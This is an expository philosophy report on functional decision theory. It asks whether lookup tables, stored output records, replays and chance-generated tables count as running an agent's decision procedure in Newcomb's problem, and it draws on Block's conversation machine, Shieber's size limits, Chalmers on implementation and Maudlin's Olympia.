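# Recordings, Replays and Lookup Tables as Instances of a Decision Procedure

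## Five artifacts and two kinds of counterfactual

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when the results of its choice are uncertain. Under most of its theories, the agent should maximise expected utility. This means weighting the value of each possible outcome of an action by how probable it would be if the agent acted that way, adding up the results, and picking the action with the highest total. The theories differ on what "if the agent acted that way" means. The difference doesn't affect everyday choices, but it matters when something else has already worked out what the agent will do and acted on the answer.

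Under functional decision theory (FDT) and its relatives, an agent should choose as if it settled the output of every system that runs its decision procedure, wherever and whenever that system runs. An exact duplicate in the next room is an easy case. But some things carry an agent's answer without obviously running anything, such as a note of what it chose yesterday, a recording of the computation that someone plays back step by step, or a table that lists its answers in advance. The theories leave partly open whether the agent should treat the contents of these as up to it too.

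### Newcomb's problem

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). Before the agent arrived, a predictor who is right 99% of the time put the million in box B if she expected the agent to one-box, and otherwise left it empty. She has since left.

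Under causal decision theory (CDT), an act's value depends only on what it would cause. Nothing the agent does now can change the probability p that box B is full. One-boxing is therefore worth p times $1,000,000, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, and the agent should take both boxes. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an act's value depends on what it would be evidence for. If the agent one-boxes, box B is 99% likely to be full, so the expected value is $990,000. If the agent two-boxes, box B is 99% likely to be empty, so the expected value is only $11,000. Under EDT, then, the agent should take only box B.

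FDT also recommends one-boxing, with the same two figures but for a different reason, which Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). FDT and standard EDT disagree on the smoking lesion problem, where a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Standard EDT recommends not smoking, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. CDT and FDT recommend smoking. FDT is an attempt to build a decision rule on the difference between a predictor, which works out what the agent will do, and a lesion, which doesn't.

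Philosophers still disagree about which answer to Newcomb's problem is right. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) defends two-boxing with a series of problems that lead up to Newcomb's in small steps. Anyone who rejects the causal answer at the end has to say at which step it went wrong.

### The FDT rule and the two calculators

Write f for the agent's decision function, the mapping from its possible inputs to its choices. In a slightly shortened notation, FDT tells an agent with input x to choose

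argmax over a of E(V | do(f(x) = a))

The input x is all the information the agent has, including what it has observed. The letter a stands for an action available to the agent, V for the value of the outcome, and E for the expected value under the agent's own probabilities. "Argmax over a" means the action with the highest expected value. The do operator, which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation, sets one variable in a model to a chosen value, recalculates everything downstream of it, and leaves the rest unchanged.

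CDT's rule has the same form as FDT's, but its do operator sets the agent's physical act, while FDT's sets the output of the function. Setting that output also determines the act and affects anything else in the model that depends on it. In Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from f(x) to the agent's act and another runs from f(x) to the prediction, which determines what is in box B. Setting f(x) to "two-box" therefore makes it 99% likely that the box is empty. This requires no signal back in time, because the act and the prediction both depend on f(x).

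For this to work, the agent needs to know which things depend on f(x). Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence and explain it with two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure the other shows it too, even if the machines differ in design and have never been in contact. On this definition, two physical systems that compute the same function both depend subjunctively on that function, whether or not they share a history. If humans had built one calculator and aliens had built the other at the opposite end of the universe, arithmetic would still explain why the answers match.

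Two further examples show what subjunctive dependence includes and excludes. In the first, a scribe in Paris writes down what one of the calculators displays. Yudkowsky and Soares count her note as subjunctively dependent on the output, since she would have written something different had the calculator displayed something different. They treat ordinary causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. In the second, the Paris calculator and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink. Their colours are not subjunctively dependent, because the Tokyo calculator would still have been pink if the Paris one had been green.

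The scribe doesn't quite fit the preceding definition, because she does no addition. Her note depends on the sum because it comes from a machine that did the adding, so a thing can apparently depend on a function without computing it. This distinction doesn't matter for arithmetic, but it is central when a predictor works from notes.

### What the predictor consults

Suppose an agent has a deterministic decision function f with four inputs. In the first, the agent can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill. The second is a prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin, where each must cooperate or defect. In the third, a driver has rescued the agent from the desert and brought it to the city, where it can pay her the $1,000 it promised or leave without paying. The fourth, x*, is Newcomb's problem. f returns the answers that Yudkowsky and Soares say FDT gives: take the $100 bill, cooperate, pay,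 and one-box. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor consults something that gives an answer for x* instead of guessing, and she fills box B if and only if that answer is "one-box".

She might consult any of five things:

- A fresh run of f. She feeds x* to a working copy of the agent's decision procedure, lets it deliberate to the end and reads off the result.
- A compiled table. Yesterday someone ran f on all four inputs and wrote each output next to its input. The predictor finds the row for x* and reads across.
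- An output record. Yesterday someone ran f on x* alone and kept a slip of paper that reads "one-box". Nothing on the slip shows how f got there.
- A replay. Someone stored every internal state that the procedure passed through during yesterday's run on x*. A machine now forces a copy of the hardware through those states in order, and it ends up displaying "one-box".
- A chance table. It has the same four rows as the compiled table, but they came from throwing dice. Nobody ever ran f to make it, and the match is pure luck.

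The compiled table, the output record and the replay are derived artifacts, meaning that an earlier run of f produced their contents. The chance table looks exactly like the compiled table, but no run of f produced its contents.

The agent's input includes whatever it knows about the predictor's method, so x* differs slightly from one case to the next. Yesterday's run counts as a run on x* only if the procedure had the same information then as the agent has now. If it did, a deterministic f must give the same answer both times. If the record is correct, an agent that two-boxes will find box B empty. This is consistent with CDT, EDT and FDT, which differ on whether it gives the agent a reason to one-box.

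### Changing the input and changing the output

The question "What would this artifact have done if circumstances had been different?" can mean two things here, and they are easy to confuse.

An input counterfactual supposes that the system had received a different input. If someone had typed 6288 + 1049, a working calculator would have displayed 7337. Such claims are about ordinary events that could have happened, and an experimenter can often check them by entering the other input. A system passes the input test for f if it would have returned the same output as f for each of the four inputs.

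An output counterfactual keeps the input fixed and supposes that the function had returned something else. If 6288 + 1048 had equaled a different number, both calculators would have displayed that number. No experiment can check this, because the supposition contradicts arithmetic. An artifact passes the output test if it would have answered "two-box" for x* had f(x*) been "two-box". FDT relies on this kind of claim, since do(f(x*) = two-box) is such a supposition.

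| What the predictor consults | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh run of f | passes | passes |
| Compiled table | passes on all four inputs | can pass, through the earlier run on x* |
| Output record for x* | fails | can pass, through the earlier run on x* |
| Replay of the run on x* | fails | can pass, through the earlier run on x* |
| Chance table | passes on all four inputs | fails |

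The slip of paper and the replay both fail the test in the input column. When an agent has to choose between a $1 bill and a $100 bill, the slip still reads "one-box", which isn't one of the options. The replay has internal activity, but it goes through the states of yesterday's run whatever the input. Both tables pass because they have a correct row for every input that f covers, and the test doesn't depend on where the rows came from.

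In the output column, the result depends entirely on the record's history. In the FDT graph for the output record, arrows run from f(x*) to yesterday's run, from the run to the slip of paper, and from the slip to box B. A separate arrow runs from f(x*) to what the agent does today. If f(x*) is set to "two-box", the change passes down both branches, so the slip reads "two-box" and the box is empty. One-boxing therefore yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000. Without the arrow into yesterday's run, changing f(x*) leaves the slip and the contents of the box unchanged, so two-boxing wins by $1,000.

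Most of these verdicts are inferences from the scribe and the calculators, but the verdict on a written record has direct support. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) discuss a story in which Death perfectly predicts which city a man will be in tomorrow and waits for him there. They allow that Death may know nothing about how the man decides and only look him up in an appointment book. They say that if the man thinks the book is reliable, he sees its contents as depending on how his decision procedure behaves. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the story the same way, holding that an FDT agent who imagines choosing differently also imagines different writing in the book. Neither paper describes how the entry got there in enough detail to tell whether it is a stored output or a stored run. Extending the verdict to compiled tables and replays requires the further assumption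 that different kinds of derived artifact should be treated alike.

The chance table's entry in the grid is the hardest to justify. The case for "fails" is that its rows match f only as the two calculators match in colour. Levinstein and Soares give a similar example, a predictor who goes only by eye colour. Even if 99% of blue-eyed people take two boxes, they hold, a blue-eyed FDT agent who knows the predictor's method will see that the prediction does not depend on her decision, and will two-box. But the calculators at opposite ends of the universe had no causal link either, and their outputs were still dependent because both computed the same function. If having the right output for every input were enough to compute f, the chance table would compute f too and pass both tests. To keep the "fails", one has to say that the table computes nothing, or at least not f. The natural reason to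 say this is that the rules of arithmetic explain why a well-built calculator shows 7336, whereas nothing about f explains why the dice fell as they did.

That ruling can leave an FDT agent with less money than an EDT agent. Suppose the agent learns that the dice have produced a perfect match. An EDT agent one-boxes, since one-boxing is now proof that the row reads "one-box", and gets the million. An FDT agent that regards the match as luck takes both boxes, the matching row reads "two-box", and the agent gets $1,000. This result is less damning than it looks, because the example guarantees a match for either agent, which real luck would not. Yudkowsky and Soares want their agents to disregard coincidental correlations, and elsewhere they show how an agent that acts on such correlations can reason its way to taking $1 instead of $100.

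### Supposing that a function had returned something else

Everything in the output column rests on a mathematically false supposition. If f returns "one-box" on x*, it does so necessarily, just as 6288 + 1048 is necessarily 7336. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed the FDT paper for a journal, later argued in *On Functional Decision Theory* that there are no good models for supposing something impossible. Mathematicians' only practice of this kind is proof by contradiction, which would wreck the theory because it accepts anything that follows from the false assumption, including contradictions. On that reading, if f(x*) had been "two-box", the slip of paper would have read both "two-box" and "one-box", and every artifact would have both passed and failed the output test.

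Schwarz also worries about whether we may hold f's other outputs fixed when we suppose that it had returned something else on one input. For the four-input agent, this decides whether one row of the compiled table changes or possibly all four. If only the row for x* changes, the agent can consider Newcomb's problem by itself. If other rows change too, Schwarz points out, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem. The four-input agent might one-box because, under that supposition, it also cooperates with the twin.

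Yudkowsky and Soares draw their graphs with a separate variable for each input, so that setting one leaves the others unchanged. Only one row changes as a result, but that follows from how the graph is drawn. They say that nobody yet knows how to work out such a graph from observation, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem in the theory. They regard the difficulty as technical, because people already reason sensibly about mathematical claims that may well be false. *Cheating Death in Damascus* contains a similar admission that there is no full theory of these suppositions, or of when two algorithms are similar enough to vary together.

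Supposing f(x*) = two-box requires changing only one word in the output record. A replay contains the whole path from x* to the answer, and the supposition doesn't specify which other path would have led to "two-box". The deliberation might have differed from the first step or only at the last. The replay can still pass in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor needs only the final display. But describing what the whole replay would have contained requires an assumption that the FDT rule doesn't supply.

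### Two separate questions

Two thought experiments in the philosophy of mind can cause confusion about these artifacts. Both describe a machine that produces the right behaviour by suspiciously simple means, but the machines lack different things, so an argument against one may not apply to the other. The conversation machine in Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* looks up its replies in a vast store of sensible conversations, so it has the right dispositions to respond but lacks the processing. In *Computation and Consciousness*, Maudlin (1989) starts his machine Olympia as a bare moving arm that performs the right activity but lacks the dispositions, which it gains only when he attaches extra machinery that stands idle during the run. Block's machine is more like the tables, though programmers invented its replies instead of compiling them by running an agent. The bare arm is more like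 the replay.

Block was writing about intelligence and Maudlin about consciousness, not Newcomb's problem, but both ask what a system must be like to count as carrying out a certain kind of process. For the five artifacts, the question is whether each one is an instance, meaning a physical system that counts as running f. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* argues that there is no real fact of the matter about whether a physical process implements a particular algorithm. If that is right, the question has no answer.

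The second question is whether the artifact's content depends on the agent's choice. On the calculator definition, anything that computes f also varies with f, so every artifact that meets the first condition meets this one. But an artifact can vary with f without computing it, as the scribe's note can depend on the sum even though the note is only ink.

An agent who only wants to know how many boxes to take needs to answer only the question about dependence. If the slip of paper would have read differently, box B would have held something different, whether or not the slip counts as running f. Whether an artifact is an instance matters more to an agent who suspects that its present deliberation might be a replay of yesterday's run. A slip of paper can't be in that position, but it is much harder to say whether a replay can.

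## The view that a lookup table does not carry out the procedure

The compiled table returns the same answer as f on all four inputs, so anyone who denies that it runs f must object to how it gets its answers. The best-known argument of this kind is Block's, which he made in 1981 against behaviourism about intelligence, the doctrine that being intelligent is just being able to behave in certain ways.

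### Block's conversation machine

Block starts from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. He turns the test into a definition of intelligence, by which he means having thought or reason at all rather than being clever, and revises it until the standard objections to behaviourism no longer apply. The final version defines conversational intelligence as the capacity to give a sensible sequence of replies to any sequence of remarks. This includes paralysed people, who still have the capacity, but excludes a machine that can handle only the questions a judge happens to ask.

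He then describes a machine that meets the definition. Suppose the test lasts an hour. A typist can type only so much in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so the number of possible conversations is finite. A large team of programmers, given a great deal of time and money, writes down every conversation in which all the second party's contributions are sensible, and stores them on tape. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues this way until the hour is up.

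In a second version, the programmers store a branching tree. They put exactly one reply after each thing the judge might say, and below that reply a branch for each thing the judge might say next. This version is deterministic, which makes it closer to the tables for f.

The machine has a sensible reply ready for whatever the judge types, so it counts as intelligent under the definition. Block thinks it has the intelligence of a toaster. If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block concludes that two systems can match in everything they do and would do, even though only one is intelligent. Intelligence must then depend partly on the internal processing that produces the behaviour. He calls this doctrine psychologism.

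Block admits that although the machine gives sensible replies, he hasn't shown that it matches any actual person. To fix this, he lets the programmers use a psychological or physiological theory of his Aunt Bertha to work out exactly what she would say. This also makes the machine more like the compiled table, because its makers now get the answers by modelling an agent.

Block objects to the machine because its processing is elementary, not because its replies are second-hand. He does compare it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. But he says in a footnote that the same machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come about by cosmic accident, because its processing would be just as elementary. His reasoning therefore applies equally to a compiled table and one produced by chance.

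Block doesn't discuss decision functions, so we have to infer how his argument applies to the five artifacts. If running f requires more than retrieval, the fresh run qualifies and neither lookup table does. The output record doesn't qualify either, because a slip of paper does no processing. His argument doesn't settle whether the replay qualifies, because the replay does have internal activity.

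### Replies to Block

Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, accepts the conclusion that Block found absurd. He imagines a surgeon replacing someone's brain with a computer that runs an enormous Excel workbook. Each sheet has three columns. The computer finds the current state of the body's senses in the first column, sends the muscles the signal in the second, and opens the sheet whose number is in the third. Pelczar uses many sheets because a single sheet would always give the same output for the same input, and the creature could never learn. (The tables for f need only one sheet, because the input x already includes everything the agent has observed.)

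Pelczar holds that this creature would have the same beliefs, desires and intelligence as the original person. His causal argument is that beliefs and desires are whatever is primarily responsible for the behaviour that people take as evidence of them. The brain's input-output profile, meaning the way its outgoing signals depend on its incoming ones, is primarily responsible for that behaviour, so cognitive properties are input-output properties. His evolutionary argument is that natural selection favoured brains both for their cognitive traits and for the behaviour they produce. Internal wiring affects that behaviour only through the input-output profile, so he concludes that cognitive traits are input-output traits.

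Under both arguments, Block can still say that thinking is the way a brain achieves its profile. Pelczar grants this but says that his opponents must then explain why the wiring should matter. The philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson argue that a lookup machine is static, with everything in it written down in advance. Pelczar answers that the machine's later responses do depend on its earlier states, because these determine which sheet is open. To address the advance writing, he imagines that a demon wrote down every possible state of Pelczar's brain before Pelczar was born, and now consults the notebook to push the brain from each state to the next. Pelczar thinks he would still have a mind. A follower of Block could reply that the demon is moving a brain through all its usual internal states, whereas the workbook has no such states. The example shows that writing the states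 down in advance doesn't by itself rule out a mind, but it doesn't show that the writing can replace those states.

Pelczar isn't writing about FDT either. If his standard for having a mind were also the standard for running f, both tables would be instances of f, but the slip of paper and the replay would not, because they fail the input test.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, gives a different reply, based on how such a table could come to exist. He supposes that someone has written a program that accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind. The program runs in a loop, reading a remark, working out a reaction and updating its memory. Compilers, the programs that translate code into a form a machine can run, often "unroll" such loops by writing out the repeated steps in full. Because the conversation has a time limit, a compiler could in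 principle unroll all of it into a huge nest of instructions of the form "if the judge types this, reply with that", which would be Block's machine. Each step of the conversion is mechanical and leaves the program's behaviour unchanged, and McDermott sees no plausible point at which the mind could have been lost. He concludes that the table has whatever mental states the model had.

This is a good argument against anyone who expects a sharp boundary. It is weaker against Block, because the steps preserve the program's output, and he denies that output is enough. A fairly natural account is also that Aunt Bertha's deliberation took place while the compiler was building the table, since something had to work out her reaction to a remark before the compiler could replace that step with a finished reply. On this account, the later search only retrieves the results. The compiled table for f would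 then contain the results of yesterday's four deliberations, but would not itself be a fifth deliberation.

McDermott is stricter about tables that people write by hand. He imagines actors improvising Aunt Bertha's replies one remark ahead of the judge, then two, then three, until they have recorded every reply before the conversation starts. He argues that the delay never becomes long enough to stop the judge from talking to the actors, so the finished table merely relays their thinking. Block had distinguished such a table from a two-way radio because the person at the far end of a radio hears the question before answering, whereas the programmers never hear the judge.

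One can also agree that Block's machine is unintelligent but blame its linguistic behaviour rather than its insides. A behaviourist could then reject the machine too, and Block would have failed to show that internal processing matters. Block considers one complaint of this sort, that a tape recorded last year contains no sensible replies about this week's news. He answers that a castaway who has missed twenty-five years of news can still think. Whether or not this answer works for conversation, the complaint does not apply to the compiled table, because f has only four possible inputs and the table makes the same choice as f on each.

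### What size settles

Tables for conversation are impossibly large. A test far easier than Block's might have twenty remarks of ten words each, with a vocabulary of 850 words, the size of Basic English, which Block mentions as a way to shrink his machine. That allows 850^200, or about 7.65 × 10^585, possible strings. Most of these are gibberish, and a deterministic table needs entries only for the judge's half of the conversation, but that half alone allows 850^100, or about 8.7 × 10^292, strings. For comparison, McDermott puts the volume of the observable universe at 2 × 10^185 cubic Planck lengths, and a Planck length is far smaller than anything physicists can measure.

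For an hour-long test with remarks of up to 500 characters, McDermott estimates that the judge has about 10^367 options at each turn. Over fifty exchanges he gets a tree of about 10^17,500 nodes. (His own figures multiply out to 10^18,350, but by this point it makes no difference.)

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, turns the question round and asks how long a conversation the largest physically possible table could cover. If conversation carries β bits of information per second, there are roughly 2^(βt) different conversations of t seconds. A store of C bits therefore runs out at about

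t = log₂(C) / β

Shieber sets β at 16.7 bits a second, from 200 words a minute at 5 bits a word. If every cubic Planck length of a sphere about as large as the universe stored one bit, the table could cover 36.6 seconds of conversation. This time grows with the logarithm of the storage capacity, so a sphere with ten times the radius adds only 0.6 seconds. Signals also need time to cross the machine, which lowers the limit to about 27 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile and a more realistic storage density of a terabit per cubic centimetre could cover 5.6 seconds.

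Shieber concludes that the memorising machine is no objection to treating success in the Turing test as sufficient for intelligence. Block had already answered that the machine only needs to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. The two are mostly answering different questions. Shieber's figures give us an excellent reason to believe that anything that passes a long test is not a lookup table, but they don't help us judge something we already know is one.

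Block also discusses an amendment to the definition, which he credits to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Under this amendment, a system must produce its sensible replies without a combinatorial explosion, in which the resources needed multiply with every extra step. Block points out that this is a condition on internal processing, so anyone who adopts it concedes psychologism.

None of this affects the table for f. It has four rows and fits on an index card, so nobody can dismiss it as physically impossible.

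The table's length does not count against it either. Whether a table or a rule is the shorter way to store a function depends partly on the number of inputs. A table of yes-or-no answers needs about one bit per input, whereas the program for a rule can stay the same length however many inputs it handles. If the answers follow a rule, its program is shorter than the table once there are enough inputs. If they follow no pattern, no program is much shorter than the table. There are 2^n ways to answer n yes-or-no questions and fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand of these functions has a program that saves more than ten bits. With four inputs, the table is much shorter than any program that deliberates about predictors and twins.

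The short list also makes f too easy to match. Suppose the options always come in this order: $1 or $100, defect or cooperate, leave or pay, two-box or one-box. A device that always picks the second option would then match f on every input. This device has even less to do with deliberation than a lookup table does, though it stores no answers.

The table's size matters once we drop the assumption of four inputs. A real agent's input is everything it has observed, and the possible inputs are at least as numerous as Shieber's conversations. No predictor could have a complete table for such an agent. At best she could have rows for the few situations she expects, so her table would fail the input test for almost all inputs and would be more like a stack of output records.

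### The same function or the same algorithm

Yudkowsky and Soares say that two systems depend subjunctively on a function when both compute it. Whether a table meets that condition depends on what counts as computing the same function. In mathematics, a function is fixed by its input-output pairs, so adding 3 and then doubling is the same function as doubling and then adding 6. By this standard a full table implements f, and so do the chance table and the device that always picks the second option. But the two calculations are different algorithms, because an algorithm is a particular way of getting from inputs to outputs. If running f means following the agent's algorithm, a table doesn't run f.

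Yudkowsky and Soares use language that suits both readings. They speak of choosing the output of a fixed mathematical function, and their calculators may differ in design, which suggests that only the input-output pairs matter. But they also describe a decision function as rules and methods for getting from beliefs and goals to an action, and their agent in the twin prisoner's dilemma asks how "this very course of reasoning" should conclude, whereas a table contains no course of reasoning. They also say that the predictor in Newcomb's problem does not literally implement the agent's decision function and only has an accurate representation of it in her mind. That may reflect the stricter standard, although it may just mean that filling boxes is a different job from choosing between them.

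Neither standard works well at its extreme. A very strict algorithm standard excludes a twin who considers the same reasons in a different order. It would also separate the human calculator from the alien one, which Yudkowsky and Soares want to keep together. At the other extreme, the input-output standard admits the dice.

Ordinary calculation is full of lookup, which is a problem for a middle position that accepts different methods but rejects lookup. Someone who adds 6288 and 1048 on paper remembers that 8 and 8 make 16, writes down the 6 and carries the 1. The whole method can run on a memorised table of the 100 sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying. A table of every sum of two numbers below 10,000 would have 100 million rows and need no carrying. The small table with its carrying rule is plainly a way of adding, the large one looks like Block's machine, and tables for pairs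 and triples of digits lie between them. A defender of the middle position can claim at most that a system stops running the procedure when so much of the answer is stored that little is left to work out.

Block would accept that. He allows that Martians might think by methods quite different from ours, and claims only that some kinds of processing are too poor to count as thinking. He says these lack "richness", but admits that he can't say much about what richness is. FDT can't simply adopt his standard, though. Block also suggests that a computer that predicted someone's behaviour by tracking every particle in their body would not be thinking, because it would only be calculating trajectories. For FDT, a predictor with such a computer is about as clear a case of dependence as there could be.

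A table, like the scribe's note, might still depend on f without computing it. In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Chris_Leong (2019) treats subjunctive dependence as a relation between two decision processes that involve the same calculation. He allows that it can arise when one person does the calculation and tells the other the answer. The compiled table is like the person who is told the answer, because its entries came from a calculation of f. The chance table's entries did not, so it can be connected to f only by saying that it computes f.

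### What to hold fixed

Even if the input-output standard is right and the chance table implements f, FDT still needs an account of what the table would contain if f(x*) were "two-box". There are two ways to imagine this.

One option is to leave the written table unchanged. The row for x* still reads "one-box" but f now returns "two-box", so the table no longer implements f. The predictor reads the row and fills box B whatever f returns, so the agent should take both boxes.

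The other option is to hold fixed the fact that the table implements f, so that the written entry changes with the function's output. If f outputs "two-box", the row reads "two-box" and box B is empty, so the agent should take only one box. Deciding that the table implements f therefore does not determine what the agent should do.

The same choice arises for every implementation. If 6288 + 1048 were 7337, a calculator would either display 7337 or still display 7336 and no longer be an adding machine. Yudkowsky and Soares clearly intend the former. They have little alternative, because the agent's own body is an implementation too. If all the physical facts stayed fixed when the agent supposed that f(x*) was "two-box", its hand would still reach for one box, and it could never compare the results of different choices. FDT therefore has to keep at least the agent's own link to f. A working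 copy of the agent's procedure is the same sort of thing as the agent, so there is a good case for treating it the same way.

The case for extending this to a table is weaker. The program of a working copy doesn't contain its answer to x*, so an agent can hold the whole program fixed and suppose that it gives a different output, much as a mathematician can keep the axioms and wonder whether a conjecture follows from them. A table does contain its answer, so supposing a different output means supposing a table with a different entry. This is a reason to treat tables differently from working copies under FDT, even if they compute the same function, but it is this report's own inference. Yudkowsky and Soares say only that the agent should imagine changes in all and only the things that subjunctively depend on its output.

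An agent might try to avoid the puzzle by supposing something possible. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant in which the agent asks what would happen if it used a different decision function. They reject it because the predictor predicts the function the agent actually has. To keep predictions in step with actions, the agent would have to imagine every predictor treating the old function as if it behaved like the new one, which is again an impossible supposition. Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't suppose that it is the kind of agent who takes two boxes. Such agents exist, so the supposition involves no false mathematics.

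Schwarz doesn't discuss the tables, but his suggestion gives a clear result for them. If the agent had been a different kind of agent yesterday as well, anyone who compiled a table by running the agent would have written down different answers. The chance table would be the same, because the dice would have fallen as they did. This holds whichever standard of sameness is right. On this suggestion, though, dependence requires some shared history. If an alien had independently built a perfect copy of the agent, nothing in the supposition would make that copy take two boxes too. Yudkowsky and Soares introduced their distant calculators to cover that kind of case.

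A more basic objection, raised in online discussion of FDT, is that the theory gets the order of explanation wrong. A function doesn't make a physical system behave as it does; we pick out the function afterward to describe the behavior. When a programmer sets out to write code that squares numbers, squaring can fairly be said to explain the output. But evolution didn't start with a mathematical function and build a brain to match. The brain came first, and f summarizes what it would do on various inputs. Defenders reply that the brain's decision procedure does determine what the body does, and that FDT requires no mysterious influence from mathematics, just as two calculators need none to give the same answer to 2 + 2. The critic can accept that the procedure, which is a physical process, determines what the body does and still deny that the function does.

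The objection doesn't refute FDT outright. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they speak of logical objects to simplify the exposition and take no position on what such objects are. They need a rule about which things to vary together. But the objection makes it harder to justify changing the entries in the chance table. If a table's function is only a description of its rows, then supposing that the agent would act differently changes the agent's description but not the table's, and the fact that the two happened to match is no reason to keep them matched. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* goes further, using the example of a calculator with all its minus signs reversed to question whether physical facts determine which algorithm a system runs.

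The objection is weaker against the compiled table, because f's answers came before the table was written. That defence depends on where the table came from, which Yudkowsky also asks about such tables.

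## Replays and the dispute over unused machinery

Unlike a lookup table, a replay repeats every step of yesterday's deliberation, but it can't respond to any other input. Whether it runs f depends on whether running a procedure is only a matter of what a system does, or also of what it would have done on other inputs. Philosophers have argued about this for decades, nearly always in debates about consciousness. None of those cited below discusses Newcomb's problem, so their verdicts on the predictor's replay must be inferred from their definitions.

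### What a rock can run

If matching a program's sequence of states were enough to run it, almost anything would run almost any program. Hilary Putnam argued for this in 1988 using finite-state automata, which are abstract machines with a finite list of states and a rule for which state comes next. One such automaton alternates between states A and B. A rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it. If s1 is the range of states it passes through in the first minute after noon, s2 the range in the second minute, and so on up to s7, then A can be defined as "s1, s3, s5 or s7" and B as "s2, s4 or s6". Over seven minutes the rock then goes through ABABABA, as the automaton does. The same method works for longer sequences, including the states that f passes through between x* and "one-box".

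Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that a matching sequence is not enough. Let m be a mapping from the physical states of a system onto the formal states of an automaton. On his definition, the system implements the automaton only if the following holds for every formal transition P → Q:

if the system is, or were to be, in a physical state p with m(p) = P, this causes it to pass into a physical state q with m(q) = Q.

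The rock fails this in two ways. First, its move from A to B depends on its surroundings, and slightly different conditions at 12:03 might have sent it into some other state. Second, most automata have states they never enter on a given run, and Putnam's mapping pairs those states with nothing in the rock. Chalmers says that Putnam has matched only a trace of the automaton, the list of states it goes through on one run.

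The replay also has only a trace. It does better than the rock on the first count, because its machinery reliably forces the hardware from each stored state to the next. It fails on the second count, because the procedure behind f has branches for the $100 bill, the twin and the driver, and nothing in the replay would carry them out.

Chalmers then shows that his definition is still too easy to meet for automata that take no input. A system needs only a clock (a part that reliably steps through new states) and a dial (a part that stays wherever someone sets it). The clock readings provide the steps of the actual run, and the other dial settings provide the states that the run never enters. A jukebox that holds recordings of all four of f's runs and plays whichever one the input selects would work in much the same way. It would also pass the input test, as the compiled table does.

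Chalmers's remedy is to use automata whose states have several parts. Mallah, in *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations*, describes the condition as requiring each part to correspond to a separate region of space. This appears to rule out the jukebox. Suppose someone changed one part of the hardware halfway through a run, say the part that stores how much money is in box A. A working copy of f would carry on from the changed state, whereas the jukebox would overwrite the change at the next step.

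But separate regions don't solve the whole problem. Mallah imagines a scale with a row of weights, each twice as heavy as the last. The pointer's position shows which weights are on the scale, so under a contrived reading of the pointer, the scale can count as testing whether numbers are prime. If the right spots are chosen to count as 1 when empty, even the empty scale "computes" that seventeen is prime. Mallah blocks this by also requiring that the physical state behind an output reveal no more about the earlier inputs than the output itself does.

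Whatever their details, these accounts all require a system to have the right transitions even for states it never enters. This is a strong reason to deny that the replay runs f. Anyone who wants to count the replay as running f has to drop or weaken this requirement, and then needs another way to exclude the rock.

### Building Olympia

Maudlin's argument is about the drawbacks of the requirement. Klein points out in *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"* that Maudlin assumes conditions of this kind do prevent rocks from counting as implementations.

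Maudlin claims that three premises are inconsistent. First, for any experience, such as a toothache, there is a program and an input such that any machine running that program on that input has the experience while it runs. Second, a system can have an experience only if it is performing a nontrivial computation. Third, what a system experiences during a period depends only on its physical activity during that period, so two systems with exactly the same activity have the same experiences, and an inert object that interacts with nothing makes no difference. A computational theory of consciousness needs the first two premises, and most people who study the brain accept something like the third. To show the inconsistency, Maudlin looks for the machine that could have a toothache with the least physical activity.

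Maudlin begins with Klara, a Turing machine that runs the toothache program in the ordinary way. A Turing machine reads and changes symbols on a tape one at a time. At each step, its current state and the symbol in front of it determine what it writes, where it moves and which state it enters next. He imagines Klara as clockwork, perhaps as big as the solar system. Its tape is a row of water troughs, where a full trough means 1 and an empty one means 0.

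Maudlin then fixes what is on the tape at the start. Because Klara is deterministic, this settles which troughs it visits, in what order, and what it does at each. He rearranges the troughs into that order. If the run returns to an earlier trough, he puts a second trough at the later point and joins the two with a pipe, so that they always hold the same symbol. Given a map of the new layout, Klara would now work from left to right.

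For this one input, a much simpler device can do the same job. An arm carrying a hose travels along the row, filling each trough that should be full and knocking a rod to open the drain of each one that should be empty. A cover turns the water aside where nothing should change. The arm does to the tape exactly what Klara would have done, in the same order. But its motions don't depend on what the troughs contain, so they would be the same if the starting tape were different. The arm computes at most a constant function, so by the second premise it has no toothache.

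Maudlin now adds the missing behaviour. At each trough he places a float, latched at the level the water should have reached when the arm arrives. A chain connects the float to a spare copy of Klara, which a block of wood holds motionless in the state the program should have reached. When the arm arrives, the latch opens. If the water is at the expected level, the float stays still and nothing else happens. If the level is wrong, the float moves and pulls out the block, the spare Klara takes over from that point, and another chain stops the arm.

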